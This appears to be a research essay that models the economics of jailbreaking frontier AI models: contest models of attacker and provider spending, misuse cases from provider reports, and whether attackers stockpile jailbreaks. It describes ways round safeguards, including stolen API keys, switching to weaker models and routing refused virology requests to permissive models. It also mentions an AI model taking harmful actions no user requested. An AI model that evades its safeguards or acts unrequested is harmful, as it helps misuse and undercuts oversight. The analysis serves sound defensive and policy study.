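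An attacker can also wait for an open-weight model to catch up with a closed one. Once that happens, jailbreaking the closed model gains the attacker little. AISI estimates that recent open-weight models match the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Safeguards on closed models therefore delay attackers, which gives defenders time to fix software and prepare. As the delay shrinks, each month of protection on a new model becomes a larger share of the total protection its safeguards provide.

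### Why spending still rises

In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, a provider that is far ahead spends roughly $V_A c_D/(θ c_A)$. Both sides should therefore spend less as safeguards improve (a higher $θ$) and attempts become more expensive (a higher $c_A$). Yet OpenAI said it tested GPT-5.6 more intensively than any earlier release, then delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections. Anthropic doubled its cyber safeguards staff before Fable 5.

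Some of this effort has little to do with jailbreaks. OpenAI held Astra back partly to guard against the model taking harmful actions that no user had requested, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a "significant compute cost" for monitoring for such behavior. A provider's total safety budget would therefore overstate what it spends on defending against attackers.

Rising stakes could explain the rest. The table starts from the running example, in which the provider has $100 million at stake and the attacker has $1 million. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it and adds one more.

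| Change | $k$ | Provider spends (dollars) | Attacker spends (dollars) | Chance of break-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 980,000 | 9,800 | 1% |
| $θ$ doubles | 0.005 | 495,000 | 4,950 | 0.5% |
| $V_A$ quadruples | 0.02 | 1.9 million | 77,000 | 2% |
| $c_A$ halves | 0.04 | 3.7 million | 148,000 | 4% |
| $V_D$ quadruples | 0.01 | 3.9 million | 39,000 | 1% |

Better defense halves the provider's spending, but the increase in what attackers can gain more than cancels the saving.

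The attacker's stake has probably risen quickly. Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much in API charges. A jailbreak of Astra would therefore be worth considerably more to a capable criminal than a jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released eight weeks earlier.

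OpenAI's treatment of its smaller models supports the same conclusion. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which are less capable than Astra, launched with the safeguards of the GPT-5.6 generation, while Astra got stronger ones. The company and its technology were the same, so the difference probably reflects how much harm each model could do if misused. The comparison doesn't show whether the attacker's stake or the provider's mattered more, because a more dangerous model raises both. OpenAI may also simply be following its published rules, which require stronger safeguards for more capable models.

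Spending could also rise while stakes stay constant if providers started out as the weaker side. In the Tullock equilibrium, the price of a break-in is $C = V_A/(1+k)^2$. When a provider is far ahead, further improvements in $θ$ hardly raise this price, because the provider cuts its own effort. If $V_A$ stayed the same, AISI's 42-fold increase in expert time would be possible only if $k$ was initially at least 5.5, which means that attackers won at least 85% of the time. That is plausible for a system that a public jailbreak broke in 10 minutes. Such a provider spends at most 13% of its stake. As its defenses improve, its spending rises to 25% of its stake when the two sides are evenly matched, then falls.

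Catching up and rising stakes therefore predict the same budgets at first, but different ones once break-ins become rare. Spending should then fall if providers were only catching up, but could keep growing if the stakes are rising. The difference should appear first in biology, which leading providers have defended longest and most heavily. In cybersecurity, AISI was still jailbreaking GPT-5.6 within hours in July, so OpenAI may not yet have reached the point where better defenses save it money against attackers with that much skill and access.

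## What attackers do outside the laboratory

Attackers don't publish their budgets, so most evidence about them comes from accounts that providers ban. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more than 30 operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The operators ranged from one person with a political grudge to national espionage services.

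### Attackers by stake and cost

Apart from the paid researchers, the examples in the table come from Anthropic's report.

| Attacker | Example | What they stood to gain | What the work cost them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists and activists | One French speaker who targeted 42 European political and media organizations and got into at least 14 | A political cause | Free time; stolen AI access |
| Paid researchers | Bounty hunters and hired testers | Up to 50,000 dollars for a biology jailbreak | Skilled labor |
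| Criminals | A Russian speaker who stole 26 gigabytes of data from one company | 1.5 to 2.5 million dollars, the price sought for the data | Reusable tools; stolen AI access |
| Companies training rival models | Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges in about three months | A better product | Thousands of fraudulent accounts |
| States | A Russian espionage group that targeted over 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Military and diplomatic secrets | Professional operators and custom tools |

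These groups overlap. One extortionist claimed to have also collected legitimate bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies they extorted. Two members of a Chinese-speaking espionage group were undergraduates, so an attacker who serves a state's interests doesn't necessarily have a state's budget. Some attackers have little money but a stake that can't be measured in money. For example, AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

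A jailbreak is usually worth much less to a criminal than the crime itself. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that attackers mostly add AI to their old methods to work faster. Suppose an extortionist demands 2 million dollars and could do the same job without AI in 400 extra hours. At 100 dollars an hour, AI saves 40,000 dollars, which is $V_A$. For someone who couldn't do the job at all without AI, $V_A$ is closer to the whole 2 million. Anthropic thinks the activist in the table was in this position, because a year earlier such a campaign would have taken many skilled people.

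### Stolen access and illicit prices

Many attackers pay nothing for computing. The activist used only stolen API keys for a month. These are the codes that let software use a model and charge the cost to an account. Affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A stolen key also hides the attacker, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

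FAR.AI's prices of 58 and 278 dollars per jailbreak overstate the cash cost for these attackers, since somebody else pays the API charges. But stolen keys can be resold, so an attacker who uses one gives up the money from selling it. Using stolen keys also doesn't reduce the cost of skilled labor.

Prices in this market are poor evidence of what jailbroken access is worth, because buyers can't easily check what they are getting. One group of Russian and Ukrainian speakers sold cheap access to Claude, secretly passed customers' requests to a different model, and installed software that stole the customers' credentials. A seller like this can set almost any price, because its main income comes from the stolen credentials. Useful price data would have to come from test purchases or seized sales records that show what the buyer received.

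A lot of misuse needs no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio used Claude to write about 2.4 million messages in two weeks for fake dating profiles, under instructions that read like those for an ordinary role-play app. A Russian procurement manager asked for price quotes and tender documents that each looked routine on their own. These operations spent money on accounts and on hiding their location, and little or nothing on breaking safeguards. Counting their whole budgets as $c_A e_A$ would greatly overstate spending on jailbreaks.

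### Many small efforts or a few large ones

In a Tullock contest with $r = 1$, every attacker who faces the provider alone makes some effort, whereas in an all-pay contest most attackers make no effort and a few make a great deal.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to a standard catalog of attack techniques. The typical account used AI for 16 techniques, and 69% of accounts wanted help developing tools, mostly malware. Another 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used AI to move through a network they had already broken into, and these had the highest average risk scores.

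Attackers appear to make many moderate efforts and a few serious ones, but the number of techniques they use is a poor guide to their spending. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic exposed in November 2025 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, while several low-risk accounts used more.

Public reports of large campaigns seem to support the all-pay contest model, but they cover a selective set of cases. In the roughly 20 months to October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported over 40 networks, or about two a month. Providers publish the cases they find most notable, and Anthropic says its cases aren't typical misuse. Guru and colleagues likewise included only accounts with enough detail to classify, which leaves out people who tried once and gave up.

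A provider's records can greatly overstate the share of attackers who make large efforts. Suppose 10,000 people each spend an hour trying to misuse a model, and 100 people each spend 200 hours. If the provider documents 0.1% of the first group and half of the second, its records will contain 10 small efforts and 50 large ones. Large efforts would make up 83% of the records but only 1% of the attackers. The bias can also run the other way, since the most skilled attackers may avoid detection altogether. Providers learn of some cases only through outsiders. For example, OpenAI began investigating the Cambodian network described in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) after a lead from WhatsApp.

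The number of banned accounts is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news, and Alibaba used thousands. But a single account used to draft a grant application for research on poxviruses belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers.

When attacks cost less, the Tullock contest predicts bigger attacks and the all-pay contest predicts more of them. AI tools improved greatly during the year that Guru and colleagues studied, but their data don't clearly favor either prediction. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half to 56.1% in the second, which suggests bigger attacks. However, the median number of techniques stayed at 16, and better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. The risk score also measures how much the AI model helped and how much harm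 could follow, rather than what the attacker spent.

Even reliable evidence that a few attackers put in heavy effort wouldn't prove that the contest is all-pay. In a Tullock contest too, a strong provider's defense against its best attacker keeps weaker ones out. Neither model explains why many people make a quick attempt with almost no chance of success, unless they enjoy trying.

Attackers' behavior after a ban is more informative. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Another banned operator, who ran a platform for virologists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, was back within days. This persistence doesn't fit the all-pay prediction for a weaker attacker. These attackers behave more like the stronger side, at least in the contest over access. Opening a new account is cheap, and a provider can't make it much harder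 without annoying legitimate customers.

### Why most possible victims escape

Security economists faced a similar puzzle before modern AI. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley asked why most internet users come to no harm each year, although many are easy to attack. They argued that an attack on a large population has to be profitable on average. Guessing a password from the name of someone's dog might open a few bank accounts, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost more than those accounts are worth.

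Suppose 1% of people are vulnerable to some fraud, each victim loses 500 dollars, and an attempt costs the criminal 10 dollars. An attempt brings in 5 dollars on average, so nobody makes one, and the vulnerable 1% stay safe because the criminal can't tell who they are. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt to 1 dollar, the criminal makes an average of 4 dollars per attempt and should target everybody. A gradual fall in costs can therefore produce a sudden rise in attacks. Anthropic similarly argues that automation lowers the cost of each campaign while leaving the possible payoff about the same, so marginal targets become worth attacking.

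The jailbreak is a fixed cost in this calculation. FAR.AI's lower bound for the two strongest models it tested is 14,200 dollars. If the fraud requires a jailbreak at that price, the criminal needs 3,550 targets to break even. A small-time fraudster would give up, but the expense would matter little to a gang with a million targets. Expensive jailbreaks therefore deter small operations much more than large ones, unless the provider catches and fixes the jailbreak before the gang has reached most of its targets.

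Some attackers already target AI companies at scale. The Russian-speaking extortionist in the table found a way into one AI company, then tried similar techniques on about 30 others in four days.

### Where blocked attackers go

The models with several providers predict that attackers will move to an easier target, and three of Anthropic's cases show this happening.

The clearest example involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI company that tried to copy the hacking abilities of leading US models by training on their answers. It started with Claude Fable 5 but abandoned that model after its safeguards spoiled the results. Zhipu employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another US company's best model. Anthropic says they switched specifically because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

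In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models gave only limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design. The safeguards lowered the value of what the attacker got, though they didn't stop the attacker.

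In the third case, the platform for virologists, Claude refused requests connected with making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. The developer then built a system that sent such requests to other companies' more permissive models. Before releasing an update, the developer ran a test that failed if a forbidden request reached Claude. One engineer's work redirected dozens of researchers, so switching took little effort per user.

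Attackers sometimes use several models for reasons unrelated to safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio used each model for the tasks it did best.

The evidence for a move to open-weight models is weaker. A Chinese military researcher ran a privately hosted model alongside Claude, and a surveillance system built for Mali's intelligence service ran on local models. Neither case shows that a refusal prompted the choice. But a provider cannot observe people after they switch to a model on their own computers, so its reports would rarely include such switches.

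Many attackers can probably already get models capable enough for their purposes. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, concludes that it isn't practical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, because open models are already good enough for many purposes. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek, quoted by Willison (2026), believes that an open-weight model from 2025 with well-designed software around it could break into most networks, though this is his expert opinion rather than a test result.

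### How a free substitute changes the contest

An attacker who has an alternative gains from a jailbreak only what the better model adds. Let $W$ be the value of the best model's help, $W'$ the value of the next best option, and $C'$ the cost of getting help from that option. Then, as long as the alternative is worth using at all,

$$V_A = W - (W' - C').$$

Suppose the attacker in the running example values help from the best-defended model at 1 million dollars and help from an open-weight model that costs nothing to misuse at 900,000 dollars. The attacker's stake in the jailbreak falls to 100,000 dollars, and $k$ falls from 0.01 to 0.001. The table shows the effect in a Tullock contest with $r = 1$.

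| | No substitute | Free substitute worth 900,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's stake in the jailbreak | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Attacker spends | 9,800 | 100 |
| Provider spends | 980,000 | 99,800 |
| Chance of break-in | 1% | 0.1% |

The attacker's stake falls by 90%, but its spending falls by 99%, because an attacker with less at stake also spends a smaller share of it. The provider saves money and suffers fewer break-ins. The public gains almost nothing, because the attacker still gets $900,000 worth of help from the other model.

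A model's low break-in rate can therefore result from weak safeguards on other models as well as from its own strong ones. Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one of the misuse cases in Anthropic's report, an attempt to copy their abilities. Strong safeguards may explain this, but cheaper Claude models may also have been good enough for the attackers. Fable 5 was also publicly available for only about a quarter of the period the report covers.

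### Whether attackers are saving their best jailbreaks

The jailbreaks that providers see may not be the best that attackers have. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that a strategic attacker may hold back a jailbreak until a more capable model makes it more valuable, because using it now raises the chance that the provider will find and fix it. If attackers are doing this, current safeguards look stronger than they are.

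The essay offers a simple model of the choice. A jailbreak has a half-life of $h$ months, meaning that the chance it still works halves every $h$ months. Its value grows by one unit every $τ$ months, the time in which the models' abilities double. An attacker who waits $Δ$ months can expect

$$U(Δ) = 2^{-Δ/h}\left(1 + \frac{Δ}{τ}\right),$$

where using the jailbreak today is worth 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best delay,

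$$Δ^* = \frac{h}{\ln 2} - τ,$$

or no delay if this is negative. For $τ$ the essay uses 4.3 months, based on how quickly the length of the tasks that AI can complete has been doubling.

| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
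| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

Whether attackers stockpile jailbreaks depends on how long the jailbreaks keep working. Secret flaws in ordinary software have a median life of about five years, according to an estimate by Ablon and Bogart that the essay cites. Spies and criminals stockpile those flaws.

Jailbreaks seem to stop working sooner. 0DIN found that 130 jailbreaks in its catalog worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. If the jailbreaks that worked on each newer model had also worked on the one before it, a jailbreak saved from Opus 4.7 had a 70% chance of still working on Opus 4.8. The attacker would break even only if a surviving jailbreak became 1.4 times as valuable. Between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the chance was 12%, and the value had to rise more than eightfold. The count for Fable 5 is a minimum, because the model's suspension cut the testing short.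 A secret jailbreak may also last longer than one in a catalog.

Disclosure doesn't guarantee a fix either. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek technology report from December, covers a researcher who described several ways around Anthropic's safeguards in July. The researcher says one still works and the company doesn't answer emails about it. If that is right, at least one published jailbreak has lasted about five months, long enough to make some waiting worthwhile in the essay's model.

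The essay's precise delays also depend on its assumption that value grows linearly, though it acknowledges that growth could be faster or slower. If value instead doubled every $τ$ months, an attacker would use the jailbreak at once when $h$ is below $τ$ and wait forever when $h$ is above $τ$.

More importantly, the model leaves out free substitutes. If open-weight models stay $L$ months behind closed ones and growth is linear, the closed model's advantage is always worth $L/τ$. An attacker who can use the open model then gains nothing by waiting and risks losing the jailbreak to a patch. Waiting helps only if the gap widens, or if the next closed model will do something that no open model can do for a long time. State weapons programs are more likely to be in that position than ordinary fraudsters.

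An attacker who sends only a few requests a week through stolen accounts may also attract no attention, and so may profit from a jailbreak now and still have it when the next model arrives. The essay leaves out this possibility because it treats use as a single event after which the jailbreak is lost.

If attackers stockpile jailbreaks, the release of a more capable model should bring a burst of serious break-ins within days, using techniques that also work on the previous model. Providers could test this by rerunning each new jailbreak on their older models. Success would show only that someone could have found the jailbreak earlier, so dated files from a seized computer would be much better evidence. Fame-seekers complicate the test because they get the most attention just after a launch, as with the disputed Fable 5 jailbreak that Kovacs reported.

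A burst could also come from new attackers with no stockpile. According to the essay, some skilled groups may ignore jailbreaking today because current models are too weak to help them. Once $V_A$ exceeds the cost of a break-in, they would start looking for jailbreaks and might succeed quickly. A provider would need to prepare differently for the two cases. Faster patching makes a stockpile less valuable, while keeping out skilled newcomers requires a defense that is strong enough for the new model's higher stakes at launch.
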